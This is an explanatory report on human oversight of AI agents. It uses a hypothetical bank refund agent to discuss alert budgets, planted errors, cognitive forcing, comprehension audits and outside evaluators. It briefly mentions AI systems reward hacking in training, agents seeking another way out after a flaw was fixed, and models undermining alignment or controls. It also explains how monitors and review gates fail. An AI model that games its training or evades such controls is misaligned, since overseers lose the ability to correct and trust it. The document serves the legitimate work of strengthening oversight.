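Green and Brandwine both doubt that people can reliably check an automated system's decisions. Brandwine would therefore have people approve fewer actions and rely more on automated limits. Green would instead require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal. If people can't check a loan system's recommendations, Brandwine's approach suggests better controls around the system, while Green's might lead an agency not to use it.

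Their criticism does not challenge the fourth premise, since both think people handle such reviews badly, but it weakens the claim that gates make things worse. If a reviewer would have approved nearly everything anyway, a gate that takes over the approvals removes very little real checking.

Comparing employees' overall accuracy before and after a gate is introduced could also make the gate look worse than it is. Suppose a bank employee decides 1,000 refund requests and gets 99% of the 900 ordinary ones right, but only 70% of the 100 difficult ones. Their overall accuracy is 96.1%. If a gate then decides all the ordinary requests, the employee's accuracy falls to 70%, even though their judgement hasn't changed, because they see only the difficult ones. To find out whether the gate harmed their judgement, the bank would need to compare their accuracy on difficult requests before and after.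 If it fell from 70% to 60%, the loss of practice on ordinary requests might be the reason.

The same gate could also help some of a bank's reviewers and hinder others. It could handle most of the harmless approvals that Brandwine describes, but it would make failures even rarer for people who watch a system that seldom fails.

### Knowing less than before and knowing less than necessary

The claim that automated gates "erode" understanding can mean that people know less than they did before, or that they know less than they need to. Either can be true without the other, though people often treat them as the same claim.

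Suppose that before the bank introduced its agent, refunds could go wrong in ten important ways, and the overseer knew eight of them. The agent adds 15 more, such as accepting faked screenshots. With the monitor's help, the overseer now knows 15 of the 25. That is seven more than before, but the number they don't know about has risen from two to ten. Someone who asked only whether the overseer's knowledge had grown would miss that increase.

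The reverse can also happen. A loan officer who has used software for years may forget how to calculate interest by hand but still know everything necessary to judge a loan, so the bank has no reason to worry about the lost knowledge.

If K is what an overseer knows and N is what they need to know, the shortfall is N − K. It grows whenever N rises faster than K, even if K is rising too, so a growing shortfall doesn't prove that anyone has forgotten anything. We can't really add up knowledge like this, though, because one missing fact may matter more than ten others.

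The premises support these two claims to different degrees. To show that gates made people know less than before, we need to show that people used to do the checks, learned from them, and learn less from the gates. OpenAI's monitor is evidence against this in at least one case, because no one was reading tens of millions of transcripts before it was introduced. To show that people know less than they need, we only need to find risks that they have to manage and don't understand. OpenAI's staff were in that position in July, when they repaired a software flaw without realising that their agents would look for another way out.

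An organisation deciding whether to automate a check also needs to compare what people will know with the gate to what they would know without it. This isn't always the same as comparing what they will know to what they knew before. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the overseer's knowledge becomes out of date whether or not the bank has automated its release tests. If the bank decides against the monitor but doesn't hire anyone to read transcripts, the overseer won't know any more than they would have with it.

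### Direct evidence and analogy

Most of the evidence on the four premises comes from people doing work other than AI governance. Some of it involves AI systems directly, but the relevance of the rest depends on how closely an AI overseer's job resembles a pilot's or a doctor's.

| Premise | Evidence from work with AI systems | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers need to understand the risks | Google's training run, in which one measure improved as hacking got worse; OpenAI's misjudged alert in June | Knight Capital's forgotten code |
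| People learn by doing checks themselves | Developers who learned less about a code library when they used an AI assistant | Doctors who used detection software, with mixed results |
| Gates give little understanding in return | Developers who assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests; OpenAI's coding-agent monitor is evidence against | Experiments on levels of automation, with mixed results |
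| People handle exceptions poorly | Testers who approved dangerous commands from a coding agent | Pilots and students with faulty automated aids |

The first premise is well supported if it means only that some people must understand the risks. Google's example comes from a real training run with a comparison run, and it shows directly how a measure can mislead. We can't infer from it how often this happens, or how much an overseer at a bank would need to know to avoid being misled.

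The experiment with developers is the closest evidence for the second premise. But the developers were learning to write code, which is different from checking it.

The third premise is the weakest as a general claim, because gates differ too much in what they show people, and staff seem to have learned things from the OpenAI monitor that they would not otherwise have known. The premise is more convincing for gates that report only a pass or a green mark, but even there the evidence comes mostly from observing how people rely on such results rather than from testing what they know.

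Direct evidence supports the fourth premise when the exceptions are an agent's requests for approval. This evidence doesn't show that gates caused the poor performance, since most testers did badly even early in a session. For an overseer's rarer and more complicated decisions, such as whether to suspend an agent, the evidence comes mainly from aviation and similar work.

None of these studies tested the conclusion directly by measuring what governance staff knew about a system's risks before and after their organisation automated its checks. Such a test would also need a group whose checks stayed manual, to separate the effect of the gates from that of other changes.

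For example, the bank could automate release tests in half of its teams and ask the overseers in every team the same questions before the change and six months after it. If the average score fell from 70% to 60% in the automated teams and from 70% to 66% in the others, the gates would account for a fall of about six percentage points. The other four points would have been lost anyway, perhaps because the supplier had changed the model. To judge whether the overseers still knew enough, the bank would also have to decide beforehand what score an overseer needs.

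## Designing gates and alerts that keep people informed

The bank can change its gates without waiting for that experiment. Chemical plants, airports and software companies have already tried several ways of keeping people informed, and researchers have tested a few of them.

### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget is meant to prevent alert fatigue. The organisation starts from the number of alerts its reviewers can handle properly and sets its monitor's threshold to fit that number.

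Refineries, power stations and similar plants already have guidelines for how many alarms an operator should get. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, lists the usual limits. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because it is estimated to take about that long to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. No ten-minute period should have more than ten alarms. Anything above that counts as a flood, and a control room should spend less than 1% of its time in one. About 80% of alarms should have low priority and only 5% high priority.

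Many plants have far exceeded one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators got 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. Before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. These accidents show that too many alarms can be dangerous, but not that one every ten minutes is the right limit. The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to work out their own limits.

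Suppose the bank has three reviewers who each spend four hours a day on alerts, at 15 minutes per alert. Their budget is

3 × 240 / 15 = 48 alerts a day.

If 20 of the day's 20,000 requests involve a real problem, a monitor that catches 95% of problems and flags 2% of harmless requests will raise about 419 alerts. Reviewers who picked 48 of them at random would see only about two of the 19 real problems. If the bank raised the threshold until the monitor caught 70% of problems and flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, there would be 34 alerts, including 14 real problems, and the reviewers could read them all. However, the monitor would then miss six problems a day instead of one.

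The IChemE Safety Centre suggests replaying a past month or year of alarms to see what a proposed change would have done. The bank could do the same with old transcripts, including those of known failures, before it moves the threshold.

The bank might also vary its alert threshold. Conklin and colleagues propose that a submarine's software estimate how busy the crew is from signs like its depth and the number of nearby vessels. The software would hold back minor alerts when the crew is busy, but become more sensitive when open communication links make an attack more likely. Similarly, the bank could send fewer minor alerts on a thinly staffed Sunday, but lower the threshold after a supplier's update even if everyone is busy. The submarine proposal has no trial results yet.

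### Saving people for weighty decisions

People also get fewer requests if software handles actions that someone could easily undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a middle level where the agent notifies the user and gives them perhaps 30 seconds to cancel.

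A 30-second window may suit someone watching one agent. Nobody could use it for 12,000 refunds a day, so the bank might hold each payment for an hour while the monitor checks the transcript. The agent could look up accounts and draft replies without approval. A person would decide whether to refuse a bereaved customer's claim.

The main risk is putting an action in the wrong group. A refund may look reversible because the bank can take the money back, but a fraudster may already have withdrawn it.

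Some evidence suggests that people handle important decisions better. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, although they may have other reasons for rejecting plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions went through automatically, often because users had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

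The remaining requests therefore need to be more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that each prompt show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. This is a problem for the *Hitchhiker's Guide*'s suggestion that software stop asking about actions a user always approves. A tired reviewer's approvals could lead the gate to allow more than it should, so the bank should check how those approvals turned out before letting the software stop asking.

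Batch review addresses a different problem, the lack of context around each request. The agent finishes a unit of work, and a person reviews all the changes together. If the bank's screen grouped refunds by customer, a reviewer could see six $400 payments to one customer on the same page. But payments may have to wait until the batch is ready, and people may skim a long batch.

The bank could test its screens using the method in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), where 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's actions, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically, while the other linked related steps and showed their combined consequences. Because the facts were the same, a difference in people's decisions between those two screens can be attributed to the arrangement.

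### Reporting margins, changes and gaps

A release gate can also report more than "98.1%, pass". For the refund agent, a fuller report might contain:

- Margin: 981 conversations correct, against a minimum of 970. If the tests resemble real requests, the true rate is probably between 97.0% and 98.8%.
- Weakest group: 5 of 20 bereavement conversations correct, against 976 of the other 980.
- Change: the previous version handled 16 of the same 20 correctly.
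- Gap: no test included a screenshot, although 4% of last month's customers sent one.

This shows the overseer what a passing result doesn't cover. Software can find some gaps in the tests by comparing them with recent requests, but it won't list a new kind of fraud that nobody has thought to look for.

Other gates could do something similar. The payment rule could report how many refunds fell just under the limit, and a compliance mark could link to the risk assessment behind it and show whether the assessment covers the current model.

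More detailed results can also mislead. Suppose the bank reported results for 50 groups of 20 conversations, and the agent was 98% accurate in every group. About three groups would still have two or more failures by chance. An engineer should read the conversations in a weak group before concluding that the agent does worse there.

The evidence for fuller reports is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing users a system's limits and gaps, but they don't report an experiment on release gates. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* makes the related point that reducing the number of alarms isn't enough to keep operators aware of what a plant is doing.

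### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An overseer still has to think about what a report contains. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, or changing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion.

Online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. The analysis covered 199 people. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced cognitive forcing, which meant they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Some had no AI help.

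These were the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its error | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All meals: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, but it made no significant difference to overall accuracy across the meals. The averages imply that it reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. The bank should therefore use it where accepting a wrong suggestion would be much worse than rejecting a right one.

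The ratings in this study don't clearly show that people dislike cognitive forcing, although researchers often cite it as evidence that they do. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. People rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). Their willingness to use it frequently was 3.62 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

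The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. But deciding first has the advantage, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, of leaving a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer.

### Reading cases that passed

The bank can't learn from alerts what its monitor misses, so someone has to read cases that no gate stopped. The overseer already reviews 50 paid refunds every Friday. The bank could instead have its reviewers read ten random refunds each working day. Before seeing the agent's decision, the reviewer would use the customer's message and the account records to decide whether the bank owed the money.

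This works well for common problems. If a new trick made 6% of refunds wrong, a week's sample of 50 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a fault affected one refund in 5,000, the chance would be about 1%. Even a sample with no errors would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

The bank could therefore add cases from groups it has rarely tested, such as bereavement or new accounts. It should keep these separate from the randomly selected cases when it estimates the agent's overall error rate, because it chose the added cases for their higher risk.

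Conklin and colleagues also recommend regular reviews of automatically handled cases, along with a full record of what the software hid. They expect the reviews to counter complacency, but they haven't measured the effect. Reviewing the bank's sample would take two and a half hours a day, and reviewers could become less attentive because most of the refunds would be correct.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a known fault that an organisation puts into a stream of work to test whether reviewers catch it. At many airports, for example, software adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or other threat to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then gives the screener feedback. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate is too low must have more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

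Planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment with 32 participants, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms.

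The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, students did not get better at detecting the other. Eye tracking suggested that people first looked at shapes similar to the target they had seen planted most often. If the bank planted only faked screenshots, reviewers might get better at finding those but not mishandled bereavement cases.

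Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others were where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the software added a threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

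Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted threats, but they would probably detect fewer real ones. The researchers still consider planting threats useful, partly because screeners who find more of them also do better on certification tests. This supports using the results to compare screeners, but not to estimate how many real threats they would catch.

Reviewers could also recognize planted transcripts by details such as an old date format or an unusually neat story. The bank could base its plants on real past failures, with new names and amounts, and have someone check them before use. It could then mix 20 plants with 20 real errors and ask reviewers to tell them apart. If they did clearly better than guessing, the bank would need to make the plants more realistic.

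A few planted refunds give a manager only a rough estimate of how much fraud a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has a detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The bank must also keep planted refunds out of the real payment system and tell reviewers afterwards which cases were tests. Otherwise, reviewers might dismiss a real fraud as another test.

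### Manual practice and adaptive automation

People can also keep up their skills by doing some of the work themselves. Adaptive automation moves tasks between people and software as conditions change, and it can include short periods of manual work.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people did two flight tasks by hand while software monitored the engines. After about 40 minutes, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. When the software resumed, these participants detected significantly more of its failures. Detection also improved when the experimenters gave the task back only to people who had been monitoring poorly.

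The experiment supports short manual periods as a remedy for complacency. It measured an effect over minutes, so it doesn't show how much practice a refunds clerk needs to stay competent for years. The studies of endoscopists don't show how much is enough either, since doctors in Poland did worse without AI even though they still worked without it on some days.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from Santander's AI research lab, proposes a way to decide when manual work has become too rare. The method calculates the share of a process's time taken up by automated tasks and issues a warning when it reaches 80%. The paper tests this on stylised job profiles and does not measure anyone's skills. The warning goes away if a regulator requires a person somewhere in the process. That exception seems too generous, because a person who approves everything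 would satisfy it without staying in practice.

### What developers build and what deployers arrange

Mitchell and colleagues sort measures for supporting overseers into six groups. Developers are mainly responsible for two and deploying organisations for three. They share responsibility for the sixth, which is monitoring how well oversight works.

| Group | Main responsibility | Examples |
|---|---|---|
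| Friction | Developer | Hide the agent's answer until the reviewer decides; ask what evidence would change their mind |
| Design of decisions | Developer | Limit what the agent may do alone; group related actions for review |
| Monitoring of oversight | Both | Plant errors; track review times; re-examine old decisions |
| Training | Deployer | Practise without AI; learn which errors to expect |
| Workload | Deployer | Schedule breaks; rotate tasks; share long shifts |
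| Roles | Deployer | Choose competent reviewers who don't gain from approvals; remove volume targets |

A developer can build a screen that hides the refund agent's answer, but only the bank can give a reviewer 15 minutes to use it. The bank also has some of the developer's work to do, because its own engineers built much of the refund agent.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A bank might collect review times to detect fatigue and later use them to decide bonuses. If it rewarded longer reviews, reviewers could leave cases open without working on them.

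Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find the fault. But a reviewer could catch them all by rejecting everything, so the bank should also count wrongly rejected refunds. The bank could show individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer, and give managers team totals. This would conflict with a rule like the one at EU airports, where poor results stop a person from working. A bank that wanted such a rule should tell its reviewers in advance and require much more evidence than one month of planted errors.

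Unlike the other measures, breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors don't depend on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired.

### The refund agent redesigned

The bank can combine these measures within its budget of 48 reviews a day:

| Work | Daily number | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alerts | 34 on average | The suspected problem, the evidence, and any recent change to the agent |
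| Random paid refunds | 10 | The message and account records first, and the agent's decision afterwards |
| Planted errors | 3 | The same screen as for random refunds |
| Spare time | 1 | – |

The monitor combines repeated alerts about the same refund into one and has access to information about events such as the outage that led to 300 identical payments. When there are more than 35 alerts, the least urgent wait until the next day. This delays some customers' refunds, but otherwise the bank would review a smaller sample of paid refunds on busy days, just when something might have changed.

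The planted cases include faked screenshots, bereavements and claims for charges that never happened, and the bank adds new types as it discovers them. Each of the three reviewers gets about 20 a month.

Refund staff handle 100 random requests a day without the agent's help, which takes about 13 hours at eight minutes each. The agent also processes these requests in a test system, so the bank can compare its answers with the staff's. This wouldn't prepare the staff to handle 20,000 requests a day themselves, but some people would still know what an ordinary refund looks like and could handle urgent cases.

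The overseer reads two of the random refunds each day and, every few months, practises suspending a test copy of the agent. Before each release, an engineer reads the changed code and explains it to the fraud analyst, who could then point out that customers can fake screenshots. The overseer receives the release report, which includes margins, changes and gaps. An outside examiner could later test whether these people understand the agent.

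### Fewer alerts or more practice

Some of these measures compete for the same hours. The random refunds and planted errors take up 13 of the 48 daily reviews. If the bank dropped them and lowered the monitor's threshold slightly, reviewers could read 47 alerts a day and might catch 15 real problems instead of 14.

If the extra alerts caught one more $80 refund a day that the bank didn't owe, they would save about $29,000 a year. The fraud involving new accounts cost $57,600 a day, and the monitor didn't detect it. If random reading ended one such fraud a day sooner, it would save more than the extra alerts would in a year.

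The answer could be different if the extra alerts concerned vulnerable customers who might otherwise lose their rent money. It would also change if reviewers rarely recognised the fraud when they saw it, which is one reason to plant similar cases. The bank could start with the 13 reviews and, after six months, check what each kind of work had found. It shouldn't judge the random sample only by the number of errors found, because the sample also gives reviewers practice and lets the bank estimate how often the agent is wrong.

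## Testing whether the responsible people understand the system

Most audits of AI systems examine what people have produced, such as a model, its test results or review records. The bank's auditor could inspect all of these and still not know whether the overseer understands the refund agent. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't explain it, the organisation pauses the work's release.

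Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for companies that use AI to do AI research, where people seem to review code less closely than before. They know of no published scheme for checking such companies that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before they continue.

### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors first learn how the company builds its systems, much as a new engineer would. They then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and choose "contributions" to audit. A contribution is a piece of work with a single purpose, such as adding a new training dataset, and may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, including the parts that AI wrote.

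The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs that nobody read them closely. They study the code and records without telling the people involved. They can then decide against a meeting if they write a short report explaining why, unless they chose the contribution at random.

The people responsible get only short notice of the meeting, so that they can't first learn what they should already know. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold.

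The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

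Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that runs many experiments and passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stopped early. The auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, although people had reviewed every code change and all the automated tests had passed.

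The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a less critical gap, such as one left by a colleague's departure. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal.

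People can pass the audit after making a poor decision. In another fictional example, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify discarding the first result, but knows what the team did and what it failed to establish. The auditors pass the team and recommend more rigour. A pass is therefore evidence of what people know, and the company still needs other checks of whether the system is safe.

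### Auditing a team that only deploys a model

The bank didn't train the refund agent's model, so its staff can't explain the training. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what it concerns and what it is for. The bank could keep the three levels of depth that Bodkin and colleagues set, but ask about different things:

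| Required depth | AI research team | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, and process | The agent's tools and limits, what each gate checks, and how to suspend the agent |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | The supplier's test results and the bank's release report |
| Limited | Model internals and root causes of the model's behaviour | The same |

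The timing would also change, because Bodkin and colleagues want to know what a team understood when it approved its work, while the overseer needs to understand the agent as it is today. The bank should therefore repeat the audit after important changes to the agent, including those the supplier makes.

An auditor might ask how the bank confirms that it owes a customer a refund. If the overseer answers that the payment rule checks the claim, the auditor could ask to see that check, and would find that the rule only limits the refund amount.

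After a wrong answer, the bank could decide what to fix by using three questions from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight. Do overseers have the right information, can they detect the relevant signs, and do they interpret those signs correctly? For example, training won't help an overseer whose screen never shows that customers are sending screenshots.

The bank also can't stop its supplier from developing the model, but after a failed audit it could refuse an update, lower the refund limit or suspend the agent. If the supplier had withheld information the overseer needed, the bank would have to get it or restrict what the agent does.

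### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share p of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, n audits all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 audits to reach about 99% (1 − 0.95⁹⁰).

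Both assumptions matter. If managers steer auditors towards their best teams, the formula will overstate the chance of finding a failure. Auditors will probably find failures sooner if they pick work that looks risky, so Bodkin and colleagues want them to report those results separately from the results for randomly chosen work.

When auditors examine several contributions from one team, the results may not be independent. Suppose one team in four understands none of its work and the others understand all of theirs. If the auditors pick a team at random and examine 17 of its contributions, their chance of finding a failure is only 25%.

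The formula also treats every audit as accurate. If auditors recognise only 60% of real failures, 17 audits have a 94% chance of finding at least one when p is 25%. Auditors can also fail people who understand their work. If that happened in 5% of audits, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure in a company where everyone understood their work. A single failure is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the whole company has a problem.

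Seventeen passes in a row wouldn't rule out a problem either, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. The bank might change its agent only 12 times a year, so it could audit every change.

### Examining nuclear operators

Bodkin and colleagues compare their audit reports with those from other industries that test people's understanding, including nuclear power. In the United States, people who operate a reactor's controls need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, partly in a simulated control room where examiners introduce faults. A licence lasts six years, during which operators take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active.

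Passing an exam did not guarantee understanding. The operators on duty during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island held NRC licences, but they misread the reactor's state and cut back the emergency cooling water when the reactor needed more. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found serious deficiencies in their training.

The industry then used simulators of specific plants much more, and the NRC made its exams more demanding. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. But plants also changed their control rooms, emergency procedures and maintenance during this time, so we can't tell how much the exams contributed.

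As Bodkin and colleagues point out, engineers also understand the principles behind a reactor much better than anyone understands those behind an AI model. Examiners can work out what a reactor should do after a pipe breaks, but the bank's auditor may not know how the agent will respond to a new kind of fraud. The bank could still use the simulator idea by putting a known fault into a test copy of the agent and seeing whether the overseer can find it.

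### A minimum level of understanding

An examiner needs a standard to judge answers against. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. They divide this understanding into three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

- Verification: finding errors in an answer that sounds right. The bank's overseer might notice that a refund rests only on a screenshot.
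- Reconstruction: working out the reasoning behind a result without an AI summary. The overseer might trace a bad refund back to the rule that allowed it.
- Boundary awareness: recognising when the system should stop or a person should escalate the case. The overseer might suspend refunds to new accounts before knowing why they have risen.

This is less demanding than being able to do all the work by hand. Lin and colleagues suggest testing such abilities without AI, for instance by adding a bug to a program and asking the programmer to diagnose it.

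Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. While work is routine, the software makes up for what people don't know, and the gap shows only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from earlier research on related problems, and they don't measure where the threshold lies. The bank would have to set its own pass mark, perhaps by listing the facts an overseer needs to decide correctly whether to suspend the agent.

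When nobody in the role can meet the standard, Lin and colleagues would have the organisation redesign the system, change the person's role or give the responsibility to someone else. They think people should be held responsible only as far as they can check the system and intervene. If the bank gives its overseer ten minutes a day to supervise 160,000 actions, the managers who made that arrangement should answer for what the overseer misses.

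### Learning from past mistakes

An organisation can also look back at what its reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The organisation takes a random sample of AI-produced work and records how people reviewed it, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. It then compares the defect rates for different levels of review.

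Suppose the bank looks back at 400 changes that a coding agent made to the refund agent. Of the 200 that engineers read in full, four (2%) later caused a fault, compared with 14 (7%) of the 200 they approved from a summary. This suggests that reading the code helped, but the comparison would understate the benefit if engineers read the riskiest changes in full, and overstate it if they read only the short, simple ones.

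Chan and colleagues consider the retrospective the most laborious of their measures of oversight. People may disagree about what counts as a defect, and some defects stay hidden for a long time. Bodkin and colleagues add that the results arrive late and that a company can't use them to decide when to stop. An audit can find a gap in someone's knowledge before it causes a fault, but only a retrospective can show whether such gaps lead to faults.

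### Outside assessors

Outsiders who study a company's systems closely can become a second group of people who understand them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these outsiders need to work inside the company, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

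In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These redactions can still remove a great deal. In November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

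A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding the report makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

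OpenAI has agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their access is also limited. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

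OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research and Transluce can at least describe the conditions they work under, so readers can judge how much the two organizations could see.

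Assessors can find things that staff have missed, but the assessors' findings help only if they reach someone who can act on them. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment to outside assessment includes testing what its staff understand. Assessors with deep access would be well placed to test that too.

### Objections to comprehension audits

People might cram for the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors can ask follow-up questions and look for records made during the work. Cramming would do less harm at the bank than at a research company, because an overseer who studies the agent the night before an audit does know more about it the next day. But an overseer who studies only before audits will be out of date for most of the year, so the bank should choose some audit dates at random.

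Audits could also produce scapegoats. Bodkin and colleagues would make the whole team responsible for understanding its work, put an executive in charge of fixing a failure, and forbid audit results from affecting performance reviews. These rules might not fully protect the staff who are questioned, because colleagues whose release is on hold will know whose answers caused the delay. The bank could reduce the pressure on them by recording why someone didn't know an answer, such as a lack of time or missing documents from the supplier.

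Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings. At two audits a week, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take the same two auditors 45 weeks. These figures leave out the cost of delayed releases. For a company racing competitors, that cost could be a stronger reason to weaken the audits than the auditors' fees.

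The auditors may depend on the company they examine. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR took no payment for its November assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a law requiring outside audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

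Nobody has yet run a trial of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to check their work more carefully if they know they may be audited, although making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two auditors, grading separately, must agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each topic. This is a weak test if nearly everyone passes, because two auditors who each failed 5% of topics at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the auditors had missed what staff didn't know.

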